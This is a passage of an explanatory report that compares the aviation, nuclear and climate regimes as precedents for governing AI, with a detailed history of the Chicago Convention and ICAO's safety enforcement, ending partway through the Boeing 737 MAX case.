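# Aviation, nuclear and climate regimes as precedents for governing dangerous technologies

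## What are the three regimes, and why are they cited as precedents?

Since the 1940s, states have written international rules for civil aviation, nuclear technology and, later, the gases that warm the climate, and have set up organisations to run those rules. People who want treaties or agencies for artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these regimes as models, while those who doubt that such treaties would work cite them as warnings. For example, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports a speech that UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because the world held their makers to account, and that AI must meet the same standard.

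### What the three regimes govern

In the study of international relations, a regime is the set of treaties, agencies, standards and habits by which states govern one subject. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. An agency is a permanent organisation, with staff and a budget, that states create to carry out shared tasks. A standard is a detailed technical rule, such as the layout of a flight plan, which an agency can usually revise without a new treaty.

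The aviation regime governs civil flights between countries. Its main treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944, and its agency is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body in Montreal to which nearly every state belongs. ICAO sets standards for matters such as pilot licensing, communication between controllers and crews, and runway markings. Each state licenses and checks its own airlines. ICAO audits how well states do this but does not inspect aircraft itself.

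The nuclear regime aims to let states use nuclear technology for power and medicine while keeping it out of new weapons programmes. Its main treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The regime's agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which opened in 1957 and has about 180 members. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

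The climate regime deals with greenhouse gases mainly by collecting pledges from states. Nearly every state has joined its main treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), under which states later made the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target and reports its progress to a secretariat that has no inspectors. A separate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assesses climate research for governments but sets no rules. The regime also includes development banks, climate funds, and coalitions of cities and companies, none of which has authority over the others. Political scientists call such a set of overlapping arrangements a regime complex, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses climate as one of its main examples.

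Guterres's remark about accountability needs some qualification in light of these descriptions. Neither ICAO nor the IAEA licenses aircraft or reactors. National regulators and courts did the most to hold manufacturers and operators to account, using common rules from the international bodies. Aviation is therefore not a precedent for a world regulator of AI, because it has no world regulator itself.

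Three more terms help in judging what a regime has achieved. Verification is checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a state does what it promised. Compliance is doing what a treaty says. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the treaty caused. Compliance and effectiveness can each occur without the other. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. The collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by about a third, so Russia could comply without doing anything. A state that promises a 30% cut and achieves 20% has not complied, but the treaty was still effective if the state would have cut nothing without it.

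### Coordination problems and free-rider problems

The difficulty of getting states to comply depends a good deal on the kind of problem they are trying to solve. In a coordination problem, each state gains by following the same rule as the others and has little reason to cheat. Suppose states A and B must agree on a radio procedure for pilots who cross their border. A already uses procedure X and B uses procedure Y, and each would rather not retrain its crews. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the gain to A and the second is the gain to B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

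| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The two states may disagree over which procedure to adopt, because A does better with X and B with Y. Once they settle on X, B's gain would fall from 2 to 0 if it went back to its old procedure, so nobody has to punish B to keep it to the agreement. An agency can do much of what is needed by hosting the negotiations and publishing the agreed procedure.

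In a free-rider problem, each state gains if the others restrain themselves and it does not. Suppose states A and B breathe the same polluted air. A state that cuts its emissions gives up 3 units of benefit, and each state gains 2 units from every cut.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. So A does better by not cutting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither cuts and both get 0, although both could have had 1. With more states, the total benefit they forgo grows, but each state still gains 1 by not cutting. If ten states with the same numbers all cut, each gets 17 (ten benefits of 2, less the cost of 3). A state that drops out gets 18 instead, while the other nine lose 2 each, or 18 in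 total.

Publishing a rule changes nothing in this second table, so a treaty has to change the payoffs. If it fines a state 2 for failing to cut, not cutting yields 0 when the other state cuts and −2 when it does not, while cutting yields 1 and −1. Cutting is then the better choice in both cases. But no government stands above states to collect the fine. Other states have to impose it, usually at some loss to themselves, and each may prefer to leave that job to the rest.

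When two states face the same choice every year, repetition can sometimes deter cheating as a fine would. Suppose each state keeps cutting only as long as it believes the other does. An honest state gains 1 a year indefinitely, while a cheat gains 2 a year until the other state finds out and 0 a year after that. If discovery takes one year, honesty is the better choice for any state that values next year's gain at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes five years, the state must value next year's gain at about 87% of this year's or more. Faster detection therefore makes honesty worthwhile for less patient states, which is a large part of the case for verification.

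Real regimes mix the two problems. Airlines want common radio procedures, but a state can save money by neglecting to inspect its own carriers. A state may be content without a nuclear bomb as long as it is sure its rival has none, so inspections can reassure honest states as well as catch cheats. Climate change is closest to the pollution table. AI probably involves both problems, since a common format for reporting accidents resembles the radio procedures, while an agreement to hold back a profitable or militarily useful model resembles the pollution cut. The Carnegie Endowment expects competition among major powers and among leading companies to work against regulation.

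### How the comparison entered the AI debate

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's head, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating a technology. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the IAEA's historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, starts from that testimony. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published the same month, Altman and OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" with power to inspect and restrict AI projects above some threshold of capability or compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models).

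The other two regimes joined the list within weeks. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023, Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC. He also acknowledged that AI differed from earlier technologies. Powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders leaving very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

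By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single body had faded because the problems were too varied and the great powers too far apart. It expected a regime complex to emerge instead. It also complained that people listing institutional models had seldom examined whether the models fitted. According to Röhrlich, President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but also to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to secure American leadership in it. She argues that building rules for a technology is always partly a claim to lead the field. The head of an AI company who recommends the IAEA as a precedent may have a similar motive.

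World leaders still made the comparison. When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as proof that states could meet such a challenge, UN News (2025) reported. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, recalled at the same meeting that managing nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. In July 2026, when governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Guterres used more everyday precedents. He said that nobody gives a child a medicine before someone has shown that it is safe, and that toys are tested too, according to Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026).

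The race to succeed Guterres brought the nuclear analogy into UN politics, and the candidates disagreed about it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said at a candidates' debate in July 2026 that an "IAEA for AI" would be difficult because AI development is so diffuse. He preferred a collaborative platform for working out rules of behaviour, Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race* reported. Grossi runs the agency that others hold up as the model, so his doubts deserve some weight, though he spoke as a candidate who needed the votes of states hostile to a global regulator. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, wanted AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are, according to an AFP report of 16 September that Digital Journal carried as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She told AFP that humanity's most important tasks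 were to give up nuclear weapons and to regulate AI, and that the United States and China had to come to terms, according to Lrytas's *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

At the General Assembly the following week, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The Call asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews'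 *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China was among its first 22 endorsers, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

A day later Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for AI risk with independent oversight in his last address to the Assembly. President Trump told the same Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of frontier AI. Altman reminded it that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for common testing standards and international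 reporting of serious incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador favoured stronger regulatory frameworks, while the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator. Washington had proposed a narrower measure, under which the United States and China would notify each other of AI incidents that touch national security, according to Slodkowski's *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (2026). The count of 128 statements therefore measures attention but is little evidence of support for an agency, which the country that leads in frontier AI opposes.

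Advocates cite the climate regime as a model for assessing science, while sceptics point out that thirty years of treaties have not removed the danger. Guterres included the IPCC in his list of models in 2023, and the UN has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments a common body of evidence. But in September 2026 he also named the climate crisis as one of three existential threats, along with runaway AI, and in his November speech he did not include climate among the technologies that had earned trust.

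### What a precedent has to show

A regime can be famous, long-lived and nearly universal without having done much, so citing it settles little until four questions have answers.

- Did states agree, and on something that cost them anything?
- Did they comply, and how would anyone know?
- Did their behaviour change because of the agreement, or would it have changed anyway?
- Did the reasons for success or failure depend on features that a new technology may lack?

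The fourth question is the hardest to answer for AI. Some differences are physical. An inspector can weigh uranium, while a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Other differences only look physical, such as the clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses that critics of the nuclear analogy often say the atom has and AI lacks. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay, and that states drew it through years of political, legal and technical bargaining. On her account, the absence of such a line for AI in 2026 does not show that nobody could draw one.

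## How did states come to agree on common rules for flying?

States made their first general treaty on civil flying in 1919, and the treaty still in force dates from 1944. Between those dates, governments and campaigners discussed a much bolder idea, in which an international body would own the world's large airliners and command its own air force. The idea was never adopted, for reasons that help explain the limits of what the 1944 conference could settle.

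### The Paris Convention of 1919

The first international rule about the air was a ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which states agreed to at The Hague in 1899. They agreed partly because aviation was still undeveloped, according to *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, an article published in 1920. The ban expired in 1905, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities.

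The victors of the First World War took up civil flying at the Paris Peace Conference. The Paris Convention of 1919 recognised that each state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Members promised to let one another's civil aircraft fly over their territory in peacetime, but a regular airline service needed the consent of every state on its route. The Convention created an International Commission for Air Navigation, which could update the technical annexes without a new treaty. These annexes covered matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness certificates and signals.

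Several important countries stayed out of the Paris treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, and neither Germany nor the Soviet Union joined. Spain, Portugal and the Latin American states drew up an Ibero-American convention in 1926, and the United States and its neighbours signed a Pan-American one in 1928. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), the French government nevertheless maintained that the same principles appeared "in identical form" in all three conventions. France had reason to play down the differences, because it wanted to present its own plan as a small step from existing practice. Still, the rules had spread beyond the members of the Paris treaty.

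### The plan for international ownership

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister then serving in the cabinet, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and placing civil aviation under international control (Holman 2010, *World police for world peace*). Many British writers then believed that a surprise attack on cities could kill perhaps millions of civilians and force a country to surrender within days or weeks.

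A state could fit weapons to its airliners, so abolishing bombers would not have removed this danger. If every country scrapped its air force, the country with the most large airliners would become the strongest air power. Reformers therefore usually wanted to internationalise both civil and military aviation.

The British academic and disarmament campaigner Philip Noel Baker published one of the most influential schemes in 1934. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, would recruit and pay an air police of about a thousand fighters for Europe. The force would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces. Its bases would be in smaller countries, where no powerful government could seize them. Under another scheme, a single company, World Airways, would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome. No country could supply more than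 a tenth of the company's staff. Post offices would sell its shares to the public, and it could not insure its property against war, so that small investors everywhere would lose money if war came.

Holman shows that the idea had support well beyond pacifist circles. The Labour Party put it in its 1935 manifesto, and Winston Churchill became president of the British section of a society that campaigned for an international police force.

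France brought an official version to the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. The French memorandum proposed "International Air Transport Unions", which alone could own transport aircraft above a certain weight, with the figure left blank for negotiation. In each Union, an assembly of member states would decide on routes, and the Union would license international companies to fly them. The companies would choose pilots from the member countries in agreed proportions, and the Union would share out orders for new aircraft among those countries. The League could requisition the whole fleet at any time, while member states would promise never to do so.

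### Why the plan failed

The French plan depended on security guarantees that Britain and the United States refused to give. France feared Germany and would disarm only if both countries promised to help defend it. Germany, which the Versailles peace treaty had largely disarmed, wanted equal rights. Its delegates asked where the disarmament was in the French proposal and called it "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", according to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*. The Evening Post (1932) of Wellington reported that the Italians considered the plan merely a transfer of armaments.

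French sincerity was also in doubt. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, quotes a private note in which Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, admitted that common action against aggressors was an "unreal" idea and that the proposal was "real as a tactic". Davies nonetheless defends France's later conduct. By September 1933, France had dropped its demand for guarantees and agreed to destroy its heavy weapons after a four-year trial of inspections. Germany, by then under Hitler, left the conference the next month.

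Britain and the United States had their own objections. In February 1933 the British delegate, Anthony Eden, said that abolishing air forces required international control of civil aviation. The American delegate replied that such control was neither feasible nor desirable for his country because of its geographical position, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933). Britain also wanted to keep the right to bomb for "police" purposes, as it was doing in parts of its empire.

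The historian Waqar Zaidi argues in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) that the reformers wanted not only disarmament but also a liberal world order, defended with modern weapons against states that wanted to overturn the peace settlement. He also argues that British proposals reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and Britain's own strength in the air, as well as fear of bombing. If he is right, the plans themselves were a further obstacle to agreement, because the states whose bombers caused most alarm had little reason to hand their aircraft to a force meant for use against them. By 1937 one British advocate, the retired air commodore L.E.O. Charlton, had accepted that Germany and Italy would stay out, and he raised the size of the proposed force to about 3,000 aircraft.

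J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, pointed out in 1928 that whoever commanded an international air force would be deciding questions of war and peace, so Europe would have to federate before it could have one. George Orwell similarly wrote in 1941 that none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to a world state.

The conference collapsed in 1934 without having tried international ownership, so its failure shows little about whether such a system could have been run well. It does suggest that governments would not hand a technology with obvious military uses to an international body while they still disputed who would control it.

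### Chicago, 1944

By 1944 the Allies expected to win the war, and long-range aircraft had made regular ocean flights practical. The United States invited more than fifty governments to Chicago, where delegates from 52 countries met from 1 November to 7 December. They had to agree on safety rules for international flights, and on which airlines could carry passengers on which routes, how often and at what price.

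Commercial questions divided the allies. Under a wartime division of labour, American factories had built transport aircraft while British ones concentrated on fighters and bombers. The British government feared that American airlines would dominate air travel after the war. *McVey to Bruce*, a cable by an Australian official, records what Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation, had told Australian officials earlier in the year. He said that American operators had carried 80% of the world's external air commerce before the war and that Congress would resist any arrangement that reduced their business. Delegates brought four main proposals.

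| Proposed by | Who would settle routes, flights and fares | Who would fly the main routes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Airlines, using rights that all members granted one another | National airlines |
| Britain | Governments, under agreed quotas and minimum fares, with an international authority | National airlines |
| Canada | An international authority, with the last word on flights and fares | National airlines |
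| Australia and New Zealand | A body attached to the new UN | One airline owned by all nations |

The Australian and New Zealand proposal revived the interwar idea of common ownership. The British proposal had commercial as well as internationalist aims. According to *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, the strong authority it called for was meant to protect British aviation and hold back American expansion. American internationalists mostly sided with their government and industry in wanting light regulation.

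Negotiators divided the American demand for open skies into five "freedoms": to fly over a country, to land there for fuel, to bring passengers from home, to take passengers back, and to carry passengers between two foreign countries. The fifth caused most of the disagreement. An American airline flying from New York to Paris by way of London, for example, could fill empty seats with travellers going only from London to Paris, taking business from British and French carriers.

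Roosevelt wrote to Churchill on 21 November that the British limits would "place a dead hand" on the great air routes. Churchill kept to his position and told his delegates to finish only the technical arrangements. Roosevelt then warned that Congress might be less generous with lend-lease, the programme that sent American war supplies to allies, but Churchill still refused.

Meanwhile, ten technical subcommittees had drafted common rules on communications, airworthiness, air traffic control, licensing and other matters, which filled 188 pages of the printed proceedings. The Chicago Convention restated each country's sovereignty over its airspace and created ICAO to keep the technical rules up to date, though national authorities would have to apply them. Under the convention, scheduled airlines still needed permission from each country they served.

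Two side agreements dealt with the freedoms. Many states accepted the one on overflight and refuelling stops, but few accepted the one on all five freedoms. The United States itself withdrew from the second agreement in July 1946 because, according to *Chicago Air Agreement*, a New Zealand newspaper report, the State Department had concluded that it could not rely on it to open routes for American carriers.

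Airlines depended on bargains between pairs of governments. In November 1945 Britain told the United States that it would limit the number of American flights and insist on approving their fares. According to a State Department record, Pan American would get only two flights a week if it charged its new fare of $275 (Morgan, 1945, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversations*). The two countries settled the matter at Bermuda in February 1946. Britain gave up fixed limits on the number of flights, and the United States let the airlines set fares jointly through their trade association, subject to approval by both governments. Other countries used the Bermuda agreement as a model for their own deals.

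### Was it a coordination problem?

The usual explanation for this split is that safety rules are a coordination problem, while routes and fares are not, because one country's airline often gains passengers at the expense of another's. The Chicago conference is a fairly good test of this explanation, since the same governments negotiated on both subjects in the same month and agreed on radio procedures but deadlocked over passengers. Their alliances and their awareness of American strength were the same in both sets of talks.

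Later events support the same conclusion. Governments tried and failed three more times by 1947 to write a general commercial treaty. A multilateral agreement of 2001 had only seven signatories by 2019. The United States has instead made more than 125 separate "open skies" deals, each of which removes most limits on airlines flying between the two countries involved.

Mutual benefit does not explain as well why the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union stayed out of the Paris Convention. One reason may be that the benefit depends on traffic. Few aircraft crossed the Atlantic in the 1920s, so American pilots lost little by following a separate convention. The Soviet case is harder to explain this way. In August 1944 the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, said that Washington and Moscow both favoured an international authority with consultative and technical functions, according to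 another New Zealand report, *American Victory*. Moscow then recalled its delegation after it had reached Canada, citing the invitations to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, though *Time* still called the withdrawal a mystery. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, so wanting common technical rules was evidently not enough to make a state join.

American market power explains part of the outcome, though it explains ICAO's lack of authority over fares better than it explains the agreement on safety. *Curtin to Forde* (1944), a cable from the Australian prime minister, reported months before the conference that Washington would accept neither international operation of the main routes nor an authority to control air services. That ruled out three of the four proposals before the delegates reached Chicago. In *Hodgson to Evatt* (1944), the Australian delegate Hodgson wrote that he believed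 most of Berle's American delegation thought it a mistake to refuse an authority with power to regulate, but Australia had wanted such an authority and he may have heard what he hoped to hear. The United States could not impose its own plan either, because Britain and the Commonwealth controlled many of the places where its airlines needed to land.

The wartime alliance probably mattered most for timing and attendance. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of lessons for AI, suggests that formal treaties were more likely to win support as the war ended. Delegates at Chicago strongly wanted to show that they could cooperate in peacetime. When India failed to win a seat on the interim council on the last full day, Britain and the Commonwealth might have withdrawn their support for the whole settlement. Norway and then Cuba offered their seats, and India took Cuba's. This goodwill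 may have saved the technical agreement, but it did not produce a commercial one or bring in the Soviet Union, a leading member of the alliance.

The exclusion of military aircraft is a stronger explanation for the agreement than either of the other two. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, so military aircraft fall outside its safety system, and they may not enter another country's airspace without permission. Airliners were no harder to convert into bombers in 1944 than in 1932, but the delegates at Chicago were not asking anyone to disarm. A state with its own fighters and bombers has much less to fear from its neighbour's airliners than one that has disarmed.

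Leaving out military aircraft cannot have been enough by itself to secure agreement, since the Paris Convention had also treated them separately and still failed to attract several major powers. But it let governments discuss landing lights and pilot licences without first settling who would keep the peace. They took up that question the following year in the UN Charter. Article 45 required members to hold air force contingents ready for joint action, but Zaidi (2021) notes in *Technological Internationalism* that no UN air force was ever formed. After Hiroshima, the campaigners for international control turned from aircraft to atomic energy.

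## How are aviation rules enforced, and where do they fail?

The Chicago Convention lets ICAO write safety rules but leaves each government to apply them. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Its rules have force because any state can refuse entry to another state's airlines, and most airlines cannot afford to lose their foreign routes. This threat works well against small states with weak regulators, but badly against states that others depend on or that are prepared to give up the routes.

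### From proposal to cockpit

On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared with 239 people on board, and searchers had little idea where to look. Malaysian investigators soon recommended that ICAO consider a standard for tracking airliners in real time. Many standards begin with a recommendation in an accident report. Groups of experts from governments and industry then draft the text, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

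The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical advisory body, reviews each draft. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains that the Commission then sends it to governments and industry for comment, revises it and passes it to the ICAO Council, which has 36 member states. Poland's Civil Aviation Authority notes that adoption requires two-thirds of the Council, which means 24 votes. ICAO estimates that the process typically takes about two years. The Council adopted the tracking standard a little faster, in November 2015. The standard would require airlines to record a large airliner's position at least every 15 minutes over the ocean, wherever air traffic controllers were not already receiving it that often.

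After the ICAO Council adopts a standard, all member states have at least three months to register disapproval, and a majority of them can block it. If they do not, Article 38 of the Chicago Convention still allows a state that finds the standard impracticable to depart from it. That state must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO informs the other members. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Convention, and no state complies with them all, according to Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*.

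An ICAO standard applies to airlines only through national law or, in Europe, EU law. ICAO set the tracking standard to apply from November 2018, and the EU's version applied from the following month, nearly five years after Flight 370 disappeared. It took this long even though many airliners already carried satellite equipment that could report their position automatically, so crews had little new to do.

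Article 33 gives states a reason to keep up with these standards. Each state must accept the airworthiness certificates and pilot licences that other members issue if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. An airline can therefore fly to dozens of countries without each of them examining its aircraft and testing its pilots. If a state's requirements fall below the minimum, other members no longer have to accept its certificates and licences.

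### Audits of governments, penalties from elsewhere

Article 33 would be of little use if nobody knew which states met the minimum, so ICAO has audited governments since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the method. Auditors look for eight elements of a working safety system, including an aviation law, qualified staff, licensing, and a process for fixing the problems that inspectors find. The audits of 2022 to 2024 used a list of 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

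The average score for the 159 states with comparable data rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. The gains were uneven, as these percentages for the world and ICAO's Western and Central African region show.

| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2014 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 61.0 |
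| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 28.5 | 35.7 |

In ICAO's audits, Western and Central African governments now score above the world average for their laws, but barely a third of their answers on fixing known problems are satisfactory. A parliament can pass a model aviation law in a session, but grounding the national airline for poor maintenance takes trained inspectors and a minister who will back them. Because the overall audit score weights every question equally, it can rise substantially while enforcement hardly changes. ICAO partly corrects for this by publishing a separate score for the questions that bear most directly on safety.

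Some of the scores are also old. The programme carried out only 20 activities in 2025 and postponed seven others, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Auditors identified 2,862 failings that year and closed 985. The programme's current head said there was a clear need to explore time limits for results, though ICAO had made no decision.

When auditors find that a state cannot ensure that its industry follows the standards, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives the details to every member. ICAO's *USOAP Results* says that such a warning reflects poor government supervision and does not mean that a particular airline is unsafe. The other members decide how to respond. After auditors found serious failings in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted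 the warning in 2017.

The United States checks foreign governments' aviation oversight itself, using the same eight elements as ICAO. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its authority supervises airlines to ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not, according to FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. This pressures only countries whose airlines want access to the American market. Since 2013, the FAA has dropped from its list any country whose airlines have not served the United States for four years and that has had little contact with the agency.

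The EU goes further and bans airlines. It created its list after several crashes of foreign airlines killed European citizens in the early 2000s and investigators found that weak supervision was a common factor, as Pierobon (2016) recounts. In November 2026 the list covered 154 airlines, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). The European Commission considered the regulators of 16 countries inadequate, 12 of them African, and these countries accounted for 126 of the listed airlines. The list also affects airlines that don't fly to Europe, because travellers can check it before booking flights elsewhere. Only 12% of Europeans check it before flying, but just 8% would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, according to a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

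The European Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) calls the EU's list of banned airlines a strong incentive for other countries to improve. The Commission was judging its own policy, and the record is mixed. Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off the list in June 2026, after 20 years. Either the incentive was weak or the country lacked the money and staff to improve, which a ban would not have provided.

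Insurers and leasing companies add to the pressure because their contracts usually require valid certificates. Unlike in the pollution example in the first section, other countries lose little by imposing these penalties, such as shutting out a negligent state's airlines, so somebody is usually willing to impose them.

### Investigation without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention governs accident investigations. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may send representatives. The sole purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame or legal liability. Investigators should publish a final report within a year if they can.

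The case for this approach is that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. A pilot who lined up with the wrong runway and corrected in time is the best source of information about a confusing airport, but may say nothing if the report could end their career. Many regulators therefore protect people who report such incidents. Regroup Playbook points out that regulators still punish gross negligence, wilful misconduct and criminal intent.

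Accident investigations are less separate from the courts than advocates sometimes suggest. Annex 13 does not prevent a parallel criminal inquiry, and France put Air France and Airbus on trial for manslaughter over a 2009 crash in the Atlantic. Many states also lack the laws, money and trained staff to investigate at all, which is why accident investigation has the lowest average score, 56%, of the eight subjects that ICAO audits.

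### Has enforcement made flying safer?

Flying has become much safer, whatever the cause. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22 (Fortune, 2025). The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving every decade, according to MIT News. Countries with the worst records remained far more dangerous than the rest, but their risk also fell by about half in the latest period (AFP, *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study*, 2024).

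Figures for single years are less informative, because fatal crashes are so few that one accident, or the choice of which flights to count, can determine whether safety appears to have improved. ICAO counted four fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, down from ten in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of those deaths, and investigators were still working on it more than a year later, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The airlines' trade association, which counts a different set of flights, recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven in 2024, according to Airways.

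It is much harder to say how much of the long improvement came from audits and penalties. ICAO began its audits about thirty years into the decline, and the risk kept halving at about the same pace afterwards. Audits may have kept the improvement going once the easier gains from better engines and radar had run out, but the trend alone cannot show that. Better equipment is only partly a rival explanation, because ICAO standards required some of it, including devices that warn pilots of high ground or approaching aircraft.

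ICAO has said that its audit scores correlate with accident rates, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Spence and colleagues found that countries' fatality rates were statistically linked to their compliance with ICAO standards, but also to national income and population. Rich countries can afford both more inspectors and newer aircraft, so the link between compliance and safety may partly reflect newer aircraft. *Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, studied airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and took account of the airlines' finances. Airlines had better safety records where regulation was stricter, law enforcement stronger and air transport infrastructure better. This supports the idea that national supervision matters, but it does not measure how much ICAO audits or foreign bans add to safety.

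A more direct test would compare a country before and after a downgrade with similar countries that kept their rating. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* does this for the FAA's 2019 downgrade of Malaysia, but it estimates economic damage, not the effect on safety. The method would be hard to apply to crashes because few countries have enough of them to detect a change. The claim that audits and bans save lives is plausible and fits the evidence, but no one has isolated the effect.

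### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted the model with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software to compensate by pushing the nose down in certain conditions. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

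Few countries have the engineers to certify an airliner independently, so most rely heavily on the country that designed it. For the 737 MAX that meant the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the plane's flight-control software to assess it independently. Critics describe this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Capture is only part of the explanation, because Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. But after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying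 while Boeing worked on new software.

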